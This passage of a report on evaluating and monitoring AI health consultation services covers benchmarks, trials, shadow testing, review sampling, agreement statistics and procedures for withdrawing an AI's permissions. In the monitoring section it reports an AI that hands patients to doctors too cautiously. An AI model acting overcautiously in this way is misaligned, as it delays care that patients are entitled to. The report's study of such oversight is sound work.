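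Courts have not yet examined in depth whether a health chatbot is a device or a wellness product, according to Law360. Rachel Sher, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told Law360 that a court would have to decide whether the chatbot was meant to give medical advice or more general guidance. Even developers can find the boundary hard to judge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

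If a Californian clinic's chatbot had given the man the same answer, AB 3030 would have required the clinic to include a disclaimer and a way to reach a person, whom he could have asked about the apixaban. The clinic could have left out both if a clinician had read the answer first, but that clinician might have checked his medicines. With the general chatbot, he gets neither a clinician's review nor the disclaimer and contact details, even though nobody else will ask what he takes.

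## Testing the AI and the clinician together before deployment

Before an AI consultation service opens, its developers can test the AI's answers, the AI with its users, or the whole arrangement, including the clinicians and the handover to them. For the woman whose calf hurts after a long drive, they can test the answers by giving the model a written description of her leg and her journey and checking whether it recommends an examination that day. When they test the AI with users, they also learn whether she mentions the journey and follows the advice. To test the whole arrangement, they have to find out whether anybody examined her leg, and when.

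| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Whether the advice is right when the model has the facts, over thousands of cases and in each new version | Whether patients supply those facts, understand the advice and act on it |
| The model with users | Whether people using the AI reach the right decision | Whether clinicians notice its mistakes and take over in time |
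| The whole arrangement | Whether patients get the right care soon enough | Whether the result would hold at another clinic or with another model |

A bad result in a test of a model's answers is a good reason to stop, because a model that gives dangerous advice when given all the facts is unlikely to do better with fewer. A good result is much weaker evidence, since the models in the Oxford trial did far better alone than when members of the public used them.

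### How HealthBench scores emergency advice

HealthBench, a public benchmark from OpenAI, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build it, and doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. Each item is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the answer could mislead the user. Another AI model checks which items the answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

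Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* adds that the checklists cover appropriate escalation to medical care. A developer can therefore look at emergency advice separately, and should, because an overall score can hide a dangerous answer. Suppose a checklist for the sore calf gives 10 points for sending the woman for an examination today and 15 for everything else, such as plain language and advice on pain relief. An answer that does everything except send her for the examination still scores 60%.

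Average scores also don't show how much a model's answers to the same question vary, so HealthBench includes a measure of the worst of 16 answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Those models are now old, but the measure is still useful because a patient usually gets only one answer.

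Scores on a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, have risen quickly. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians' written answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 63.4, Claude Fable 5 60.9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's score needs caution because OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results on 22 September to correct a misconfiguration, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

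The physician score of 43.7 comes from a test weighted toward hard cases, so it doesn't mean that doctors get most consultations wrong. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's. The doctors had unlimited time and internet access. But OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, and a checklist may give credit for thorough writing that a busy doctor would consider unnecessary.

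### How NOHARM counts harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) score each action that an answer recommends or leaves out. They started with questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. The benchmark has 100 cases from ten specialties, each with ten variants.

Three physicians independently rated every plausible action in a case on a scale of 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant that recommending the action was an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 marked errors that could do severe harm, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

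In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answer the paper gives as a weaker example, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to prevent another reaction.

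The main score combines precision, the weighted share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that the answer included. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The table applies these weights to an invented list for the sore calf, alongside the HealthBench-style checklist.

| What the answer should do | HealthBench-style points | NOHARM-style weight |
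|---|---|---|
| Send her for an examination today | 10 | 24 |
| Tell her not to massage the leg | 5 | 8 |
| Suggest paracetamol for the pain | 3 | 1 |
| Ask her to note any change in swelling | 2 | 1 |
| Use plain language | 5 | Not counted |
| **Score if only the examination is missing** | **60%** | **29% recall** |

In tests, 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Wu and colleagues calculated that giving no advice could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than doing nothing. Many patients, however, have better options than going without advice.

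Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. This is a problem for approval before release, since reviewers find omissions hard to spot. Some of the omissions may be less serious than they look, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many missing items also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

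The grader seems reliable for this task. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an experiment in which different AI graders barely agreed on overall scores, at about 0.04 on a similar scale. Judging whether an answer recommends a blood test is probably easier than rating the answer out of ten.

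NOHARM provides little evidence about the start of an AI consultation, because a doctor has already taken the history and written the question. Its ten specialties don't include psychiatry, obstetrics or general paediatrics. Its error rates don't measure how often patients are injured, since no patient received the advice.

Wu and colleagues also asked 101 American physicians to write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but they remained worse than those of many AI systems working alone. Doctors who consulted GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's responses in those conversations. A service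 might therefore ask doctors to reject suggestions one by one instead of choosing which to copy, though the study did not test that.

### A simulated examination over several visits

Treatment often depends on how a patient responds, and a single question cannot test that. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Google ran a simulated clinical examination with 100 scenarios, each covering several visits. AMIE and 21 primary care doctors held text chats with actors and revised their plans as they received new information. AMIE used a fast program to talk to the patient and a slower one to plan treatment.

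AMIE's plans were at least as good as the doctors' and followed clinical guidelines more closely, according to the referees' summaries in the *Peer Review File, Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. AMIE also did better than the doctors on the harder questions in a 600-question test about medicines, and about as well on the easier ones.

The referees had substantial doubts about the comparison. The guidelines were British, while the doctors worked in India and Canada and may have followed different local advice. Google had generated the medicine questions with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same model AMIE ran on, so the questions may have suited AMIE. Pharmacists had refined them, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. A third referee wanted AMIE compared with ordinary language models, because otherwise nobody could tell how much Google's additions had helped.

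After Google shared some of the doctors' conversations, one referee found that the doctor in a rheumatoid arthritis case had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. Other physicians shared this concern. If several doctors in the study did this, matching them would be a low standard. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, and thought many of its questions were more like a medical student's than a physician's. These are one person's impressions, but they matter because patients using such a service may give up and close the chat.

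The study compared AMIE working alone with doctors working alone. No clinician reviewed AMIE's plans or took over a case, so the results can't show whether AMIE would have referred the right patients to a clinician. The g-AMIE study did include a reviewing doctor, but it too used actors as patients. Google's Boston study used real patients but had no comparison group.

### The PreA trial in western China

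PreA, a chatbot that runs on a small OpenAI model, interviews patients just before they see a specialist, then writes a report with their history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA at two hospitals between February and April 2025, with 111 specialists from 24 disciplines. Researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or receive usual care, and analysed data from 2,069 of them.

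| | PreA alone | PreA with staff help | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 691 | 689 | 689 |
| Average time with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 3.17 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Average time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | 3.48 minutes | None |

PreA alone shortened the time with the specialist by 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with four seconds for the usual report, so their total time fell by about 24%. Patients who used PreA alone spent an average of 6.65 minutes with the chatbot and the specialist combined, over two minutes longer than patients in usual care.

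The two PreA groups had almost identical consultation times, and the groups were large enough that a true difference of more than about 20 seconds is unlikely. The researchers concluded that PreA could operate autonomously. But the staff help came from a medical assistant, who guided patients through the chat and offered technical support without checking PreA's diagnoses. The comparison therefore shows that patients who could use a mobile phone managed the chat without help. It provides no evidence on whether a clinician should review the advice, because every patient in all three groups saw a specialist straight afterwards.

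Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that the trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct, how many patients came back, or whether anyone was harmed. A shorter visit may mean that the specialist already had the history or asked too little. Patients found communication easier with PreA, but they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated PreA's reports much more highly than the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been an improvement.

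The researchers compared 576 of PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. About two-thirds of the diagnoses agreed, and disagreement rates for histories, diagnoses and tests were only 2.8% to 5.7%. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. The earlier finding that doctors did not copy PreA's content is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had them read the reports on the patient's phone to prevent copying.

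### When the AI checks the clinician

The Kenyan trial in which an AI checked clinical officers' work took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits there had found that clinicians with an almost identical tool kept more complete records, followed clinical standards more closely and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Agweyu and colleagues wanted to know whether patients also recovered better.

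The trial randomised 103 officers rather than individual patients. An officer who had seen the AI's advice for one patient might remember it when treating a later patient without the AI, so randomising by patient would have blurred the comparison. A trial of clinicians who approve an AI's drafts would have the same problem if it randomised patients.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. One clinic contributed 23% of the AI group but less than 9% of the controls. After adjusting for clinics and officers, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI may have a small benefit, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

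The AI did improve the records. Independent doctors who read 2,000 of them found appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often in the AI group. However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in the care they gave. A service that tested only the records could therefore overestimate how much the AI improved care.

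Rare harm is even harder to measure. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Shadow testing

In a shadow test, the AI assesses real cases, but nobody acts on its decisions. For example, the software might record that it would have sent one patient to a clinician and advised another to rest at home, while clinicians care for both as usual. Researchers later compare the AI's decisions with the clinicians' to see how it performs on a clinic's usual mix of patients before its advice can harm any of them.

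The simplest version runs the AI on notes that clinicians have already written. This is cheap to run, but the clinician has already asked the important questions, so the AI gets credit for facts it might never have found. In a better version, the patient first chats with the AI, which takes the history but gives no advice, and then sees a clinician who doesn't know the AI's conclusion. If the woman with the sore throat never mentions carbimazole to the AI but tells the clinician about it, the researchers can use the transcript to identify the question the AI failed to ask.

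Suppose a clinic tests the AI this way on 10,000 patients, and clinicians find that 100 need prompt care. The AI would have handed over 92 of them and kept eight. It would also have handed over 600 of the other 9,900. Its sensitivity is 92%, with a plausible range of about 85% to 96%. The eight patients it missed still got the care they needed, and the clinic can read their conversations to look for a common cause.

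In Utah's first phase, doctors saw the AI's recommendation before they approved or refused it, so this was not a shadow test. Some of the 91% agreement may have come from doctors simply going along with the AI. The same figure would have been stronger evidence if doctors had decided on each renewal before seeing the recommendation. In Boston, patients never saw AMIE's treatment plans, but their clinicians could read its conversations, so Brodeur and colleagues did not run a pure shadow test either.

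The clinician's decision can also be wrong, so researchers need to track what happens to the patients and have independent doctors review the disagreements. They also need a rule for when to reveal the AI's hidden findings. If the AI records a probable heart attack and the clinician sends the patient home, someone must see the alert in time to call the patient back.

Shadow testing can't show how people react to the AI, such as whether reviewers approve its drafts too quickly or patients act on its reassuring advice, because neither group sees its output. It also doesn't measure how long a patient waits after a handover, because no handover takes place.

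### Measuring handover

A good test of handover measures at least the following four things, and each is easy to measure in a way that makes the service look better than it is.

| Measure | What to count | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed red flags | Of the patients who needed prompt human care, the share the AI kept | The test uses only textbook emergencies |
| Needless handovers | Of the patients who did not need a clinician, the share the AI handed over | The test leaves out ordinary mild complaints |
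| Time to a clinician | The time from the patient's first mention of the red flag until a clinician speaks to the patient | The clock stops when the software sends the case, or the average leaves out patients who gave up |
| Outcomes for patients the AI kept | Later diagnoses, emergency visits, admissions and deaths | The service counts only patients who complain or return |

Measuring how often the AI misses red flags takes many serious cases, which are rare in an ordinary clinic, but actors can simulate them. If the AI hands over all of 150 simulated emergencies to a clinician, its true miss rate on similar cases is probably below 2%. With only 30 cases, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. In some cases, the actors should play down their symptoms and mention the decisive fact only if the AI asks. Some scripts should also begin with something that sounds harmless. When Hua and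 colleagues opened a conversation with chest pain, all three models started with emergency warnings, but the models often started with home care advice when the opening message sounded mild.

Hua and colleagues also offer a way to find where a handover failed. They scored whether the model gathered the important facts, corrected an unsafe plan, chose the right level of care, and left a record the clinician could use. Even without special instructions, the models corrected the patient's unsafe plan in eight of nine conversations, but they left no summary for the clinician. A single score for the quality of the advice could have missed the lack of a summary.

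The service has to count needless handovers among ordinary patients, because tests using actors with dramatic illnesses can't show how often the AI would send someone with a common cold to a doctor. Clinicians will disagree about which of these patients needed a handover, so at least two should judge each case independently, without knowing what the AI did. The service should report how often they disagreed.

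To test waiting times, the service needs real clinicians on a real rota. It could send simulated emergencies into the queue on a Sunday night and during the evening rush, and record the longest waits as well as the average. The average can be four minutes even if one patient in 20 waits an hour. Patients who leave the chat should stay in the count until someone reaches them.

Patients the AI kept are the hardest to follow, because nobody has examined them. In the earlier example of 10,000 consultations with 100 emergencies, an AI that missed ten would keep 9,415 patients, so only about one in 940 would be an undetected emergency. A random check of 500 would have a 59% chance of finding none of the ten. The service should therefore try to contact everyone during the test. The Kenyan researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost only 90 of about 9,700 to follow-up, so contacting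 everyone is feasible in a trial of that size. Hospital and death records would help trace people who don't answer, some of whom may be too ill to.

Once simulations and a shadow test have shown that the AI misses few red flags, a randomised trial could test whether the patients it would handle without a clinician would do better with one. Researchers would randomly assign half of these patients to a clinician and leave the other half with the AI. Patients the AI refers would see a clinician as usual. If 2% of the patients in the trial would have a treatment failure with a clinician, the trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% with the AI. Detecting a rise to 2.2% would take about 80,000 in each group.

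## Monitoring after deployment

A live service can treat far more patients than a trial, but its operators usually learn less about each one. The Kenyan researchers telephoned almost everyone they enrolled, while a telehealth company mostly hears from people who complain. The company therefore has to judge from incomplete reports whether its clinicians are checking the AI too little or too much.

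### Where reports of harm come from

| Source | Harm it can reveal | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review of a sample | A wrong dose or an ignored red flag in the transcript | Facts the AI never asked for, and mistakes in cases nobody read |
| Patients' complaints | Delays, refusals and obvious side effects | Harm the patient doesn't connect with the advice or is too ill to report |
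| Incident reports from staff | Faults that staff notice, such as an unanswered handover | Faults in consultations that no member of staff saw |
| Pharmacists' queries | Wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations | Bad advice without a prescription, and errors that only a blood test would show |
| Later hospital visits | Serious illness soon after the consultation | Slow harm, deaths at home and treatment at hospitals outside the data |

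The first four could all miss the case of the man whose hospital doctor told him to stop metformin. His transcript looks complete, he doesn't know that anything is wrong, no member of staff handled his case, and the pharmacist sees a valid prescription. The service would probably learn of the mistake only if he went to hospital and somebody connected the visit with the renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to tell patients how to complain to the state before the AI discusses a prescription. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, but it does not have to look for harm. From phase two, it reports how often pharmacists send renewals back to a doctor. A fall in that rate could mean that the AI has improved or that pharmacists have stopped checking closely.

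Hospital data are hard to interpret because many people would have gone to hospital anyway. Suppose 10,000 people consult an AI in a month and about 200 would normally visit an emergency department within 30 days. Chance alone can move that number by about 27 in either direction, which would hide five extra visits caused by bad advice. Looking for particular combinations of advice and diagnosis is more informative. A clot in the lungs is very rare among people with an ordinary muscle strain, so two or three cases within a week of the AI's advice to rest a sore calf would justify an investigation. Finding these cases requires verified identities and access to hospital records, which general chatbots rarely have.

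None of these sources shows clearly when oversight is too heavy. To find out, a service has to measure how long patients wait, how many give up, how often they run out of tablets and how often the clinician changes anything. Doctronic's doctors judged 31% of its clinical handovers overly cautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, describes the system's overcaution as "good". That is reasonable early in a pilot, but overcaution also makes patients wait. Under the agreement, patient satisfaction and time to renewal won't be measured until phase three. By then, doctors will no longer approve every renewal, so Doctronic needs to record waiting times now to find out how much delay that approval causes.

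### Reviewing a sample

Suppose a service gave harmful advice in five consultations this month and its doctors read a random 10% of all cases. Each harmful case has a 90% chance of going unread, so the chance that all five go unread is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%. The doctors therefore have a 41% chance of reading at least one. They must also recognise the harm. The last column of the table assumes they recognise it in one of every three harmful cases they read, in line with the catch rate Biro and colleagues found for errors in drafted messages.

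| Share of cases read | Chance of reading at least one of five harmful cases | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 8% |
| 10% | 41% | 16% |
| 25% | 76% | 35% |
| 45% | 95% | 56% |

Doctors can find more harm in the same time if they choose cases by risk. Suppose they can read 1,000 of 10,000 consultations, and four of the five harmful ones are among 800 that involve blood thinners, small children or pain in one leg. If they read all 800 and a random 200 of the rest, they will read at least four of the harmful cases. The random 200 are still necessary because no list of known risks covers every kind of mistake. The service must also weight the results to estimate the rate of harm across all consultations. Without weighting, four harmful cases in 1,000 would give a rate of 0.4%, eight times the true rate of 0.05%, because the doctors read the riskiest cases.

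Doctronic's proposal, part of its agreement with Utah, also has a language model review every patient interaction. No case goes unreviewed, but the reviewing model may also overlook a question the first AI failed to ask. It could help by flagging suspicious cases for doctors, as long as they also read some of the cases it passed.

### Reading an agreement rate

An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless readers know how often doctors approve requests. If doctors approve 90% of requests, software that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time. The table compares three invented systems on the same 100 requests, of which a doctor would approve 90 and refuse 10.

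| System | Agreement rate | Kappa | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90% | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Balanced | 92% | 0.56 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 90 |
| Cautious | 88% | 0.54 | 9 of 10 | 11 of 90 |

The cautious system has the lowest agreement rate, but it stops nine of the ten requests that a doctor would refuse. A regulator who required 90% agreement would reject this system and accept the one that approves every request.

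Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the AI and the doctor decided independently, each approving as often as they do now. The balanced system and the doctor both approve 90% of requests. By chance, they would both approve 81% and both refuse 1%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.10 divided by 0.18, or 0.56. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

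Kappa is low for the system that approves everything, but it is about the same for the balanced and cautious systems because it weights needless refusals and dangerous approvals equally. A service should therefore also publish the last two columns of the table.

In Doctronic's early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If doctors also agreed with 69% of its other decisions, and would have approved renewal in the remaining 31%, overall agreement was roughly 85% and kappa about 0.61. Under the same assumptions, approving every request would have matched the doctors' decisions in 74% of cases. The AI was evidently doing more than approving every request, even if some doctors simply followed its recommendation.

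In blinded double review, two doctors decide each case separately, without seeing the AI's decision or each other's, so neither decision can influence them. The service then compares how often the AI agrees with each doctor to how often the doctors agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now calls for a similar comparison in companies' quarterly public reports, which should compare the AI's disagreement rate with a measured rate of disagreement between humans and describe the disputed cases. The State of Utah has told the medical board that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other.

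That comparison is only as reliable as the doctors' review. In Doctronic's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also read the renewals that the first accepted, and questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have accepted about 86% of renewals.

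Even a properly blinded comparison of disagreement rates can miss dangerous errors. The AI may disagree with two doctors about kidney failure just as often as they disagree with each other about harmless matters, such as whether to supply 30 or 90 tablets. And if the AI and both doctors see the same incomplete record, they may all agree on the wrong answer.

### When no harm has appeared

Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has said its pilot produced no adverse events. The pilot had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, too few to rule out a fairly high rate of harm.

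If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no harm in 600 cases, the true rate could still be 3/600, or 1 in 200. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a service needs about 30,000 cases without harm. At the pilot's pace of under 600 renewals in nine months, that would take more than 37 years.

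If a service has seen one harmful case, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the service needs roughly 47,000 cases in all, rather than 30,000, to rule out a rate of harm above 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the service would have noticed any harm. If it would notice only half of all harms, 600 cases with no reported harm count as only 300, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises to 1 in 100. A service that relies on a 10% sample has checked only 3,000 of its 30,000 cases. If the reviewers recognise every error and find none, that sample is enough to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000.

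The cases must also be independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat usage was "off the charts", so there were fewer patients than renewals. A man who was well after his amlodipine renewal in March will probably be well after the next one in June, so the second renewal adds less evidence than a new patient's would. A doctor also approved each renewal in the pilot, so the absence of harm cannot show how the AI would have done alone.

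### What live services have published

Most published figures on AI services that deal directly with patients come from the companies themselves. In its application to Utah, Doctronic cited a comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Doctronic co-founders Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz were among the researchers. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan was consistent with theirs in 99.2%. The difference between the two figures suggests that many urgent-care complaints get similar treatment whatever the exact diagnosis, so agreement on treatment may be easy to achieve.

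The researchers found no invented medical statements, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Among visits where the AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses, experts judged the AI better in 36.1%. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing how many of the other visits were ties and how many favoured the clinician.

The Utah pilot's agreement rates and clean safety record are also based on the company's own data, at least until the volunteer clinicians finish their review.

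*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that advised clinicians, not patients, in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found that the AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them. They also found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. A service that monitored only whether its advice followed guidelines would have missed most of these harmful recommendations.

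The tool also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 encounters. The review cannot show whether patients were better off overall, because one harmful recommendation may outweigh several small improvements, and notes are an imperfect record of treatment.

There is very little comparable evidence about chatbots that patients use directly. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, searched two databases up to August 2026 and screened about 3,700 records. It found that earlier reviews consistently called the lack of assessment after deployment a critical gap, and that the closest evaluations of medical chatbots in real use took place under physicians' supervision. The services with the least oversight therefore also seem to have the least monitoring data.

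### When the model changes

An AI service can change without patients noticing. The developer of the underlying language model may replace it with a new version, or the service may rewrite the model's instructions or change the threshold for handing a patient over to a clinician. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, lists version management among the controls for generative AI in clinical use. At a minimum, the service should record the model version, instructions and thresholds used in every consultation, or it cannot tell which version gave a patient bad advice.

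After a change of model, a service needs to retest at least the following:

- whether the AI still asks everyone about regular medicines, allergies and pregnancy
- how many simulated emergencies it misses, including those in which the patient plays down the symptoms
- whether its confidence still matches its accuracy, since an old threshold may hand over far too few cases
- how many ordinary patients it hands over, because a jump could overwhelm the clinicians on duty
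- whether reviewers still catch planted errors, as they may trust more fluent drafts too readily

Comparing only totals can hide new faults. Suppose the old model recognised 92 of 100 test emergencies and the new one recognises 94. The new model may have caught seven that the old one missed while missing five that the old one caught. Doctors should read those five cases before the update goes out. The test needs actors or simulated patients, since old transcripts already contain the answers to the old model's questions.

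Changing the model also weakens the evidence from earlier cases. If a service changes models every three months, it needs 10,000 consultations a month to collect 30,000 on each version. Evidence about parts that stay the same, such as the identity check or the list of excluded drugs, is more likely to remain valid.

Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes to train its AI further and to update the system's guidelines and safety settings regularly. The director of the AI office must approve any amendment to the company's proposal in writing, but the agreement does not require Doctronic to repeat phase one after changing its model. A drug group could therefore be exempted from full review based on one model's performance and remain exempt under a different model. Utah has listed oversight throughout a model's life, including checks for drift and bias, among the approaches it might adopt in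 the long term.

Medical-device regulators have a more developed method for planned changes. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but normally needs one for a significant change outside the plan. In 2023, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for such plans.

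The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, though its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. A substantial modification will require a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn, changes that the maker defined in advance and included in the original assessment will not count as substantial.

These plans suit a change such as retraining the same model on new photographs of skin. It is much harder to describe in advance how an entirely new language model will behave in conversation, so a plan for that change would have to rely on strict tests that the new model must pass. Doctronic's AI has no such plan with the FDA because the agency has not authorised it as a device.

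A service may also need to reconsider a permission when the software hasn't changed. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that an AI can become unsuitable for autonomous use as the patient's condition changes. The man on amlodipine may have been a good candidate for automatic renewal at 58 but not at 60, after two falls and a diagnosis of kidney disease. The paper recommends a lasting record of the AI's important actions, unresolved uncertainties and unfinished tasks, with a named owner for each task. This record should carry over when the model is replaced, so that the new version can follow up on a pending blood test.

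### The autonomy safety case

A safety case is a document in which developers argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, writing one helps expose hidden assumptions. Liu and Liu's autonomy safety case applies this method to the AI's authority to act. The evidence must come from the place where the system runs, so a good exam score or a trial at another hospital would not be enough by itself.

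The table sketches such a case for one A3 permission, with invented figures.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | Renew amlodipine at the same dose for up to 90 days without a doctor's approval |
| Patients | Adults on a stable dose with a recent blood pressure reading |
| Evidence | 3,000 blinded reviews of amlodipine renewals on the current model, with no serious error |
| What the evidence supports | A rate of serious error below about 1 in 1,000, if reviewers would have recognised one |
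| Remaining risk | Another doctor has stopped the drug, but the pharmacy record does not show it |
| Supporting conditions | The pharmacy record is available, a doctor is on duty for handovers, and the model is unchanged |

Readers can challenge this document. A pharmacist might object that the reviewers saw only the pharmacy record, so they could not have known if a hospital had stopped a drug. The service would then have to check a sample against hospital notes or narrow the permission. The document could not also support automatic renewal of metformin, because that requires evidence about kidney tests.

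Some tasks should never reach this stage. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* has a separate tier for work that physicians must lead, such as high-stakes judgements that might cause irreversible harm or whose results are hard to verify.

Liu and Liu's examples show how to classify a system but do not establish that any system is safe. A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to present the evidence favourably, so an outside evaluator should have access to the underlying cases.

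### Withdrawing a permission

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action, and each response suits a different kind of fault. If the pharmacy network is down, the AI withholds the renewal it is processing. If reviewers find that the AI has renewed metformin for patients with failing kidneys, the service downgrades metformin from A3 to A2, so that a doctor must once again approve each renewal. If patients on several unrelated drugs come to harm and nobody knows why, the service suspends all automatic renewals.

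The service should write down before it starts what will trigger a return to doctor approval, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results once it depends on the revenue. One serious injury that the AI probably caused should be enough to restore approval for that drug group the same day. Less serious errors need a numerical limit. Suppose doctors review 100 random renewals a month and normally object to two. If the limit is six objections, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about 1.5% of months. If the true objection rate rises to 6%, the service has a 56% chance of detecting the change in the first month and an 81% chance within two. A limit of four would detect it sooner but cause many more false alarms.

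Utah's rules give the state broad power but few automatic triggers. Either side can end the Doctronic agreement at any time for any reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) told the medical board that it could act "if safety benchmarks are not met", but the agreement sets no pass marks, so the office would have to decide after the fact whether a result was bad enough. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office may first ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem.

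The sandbox can also offer companies a "cure period", for example 30 days, to correct a breach without immediate penalties. Thirty days is reasonable for a late report but much too long for a fault that sends out dangerous prescriptions. Nolla's acne pilot has a better rule, which returns the pilot to full review by doctors after a severe adverse event.

A service can downgrade a permission only if it still has enough doctors to do the work. If 10,000 automatic renewals a month now require approval at three minutes each, the service needs 500 more hours of doctors' time each month. A company that has let its reviewers go will face pressure to keep the AI running, because stopping it could leave patients without their tablets. Services should therefore keep reserve doctors under contract and test the arrangement, perhaps by having doctors approve every renewal for one drug group for a day.

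Before restoring the permission, the service should find the cause, retest the corrected version and collect new approved cases in the affected drug group. If doctors missed the original fault because they could not see kidney results, reviewing another 250 renewals without those results would not justify restoring the permission.
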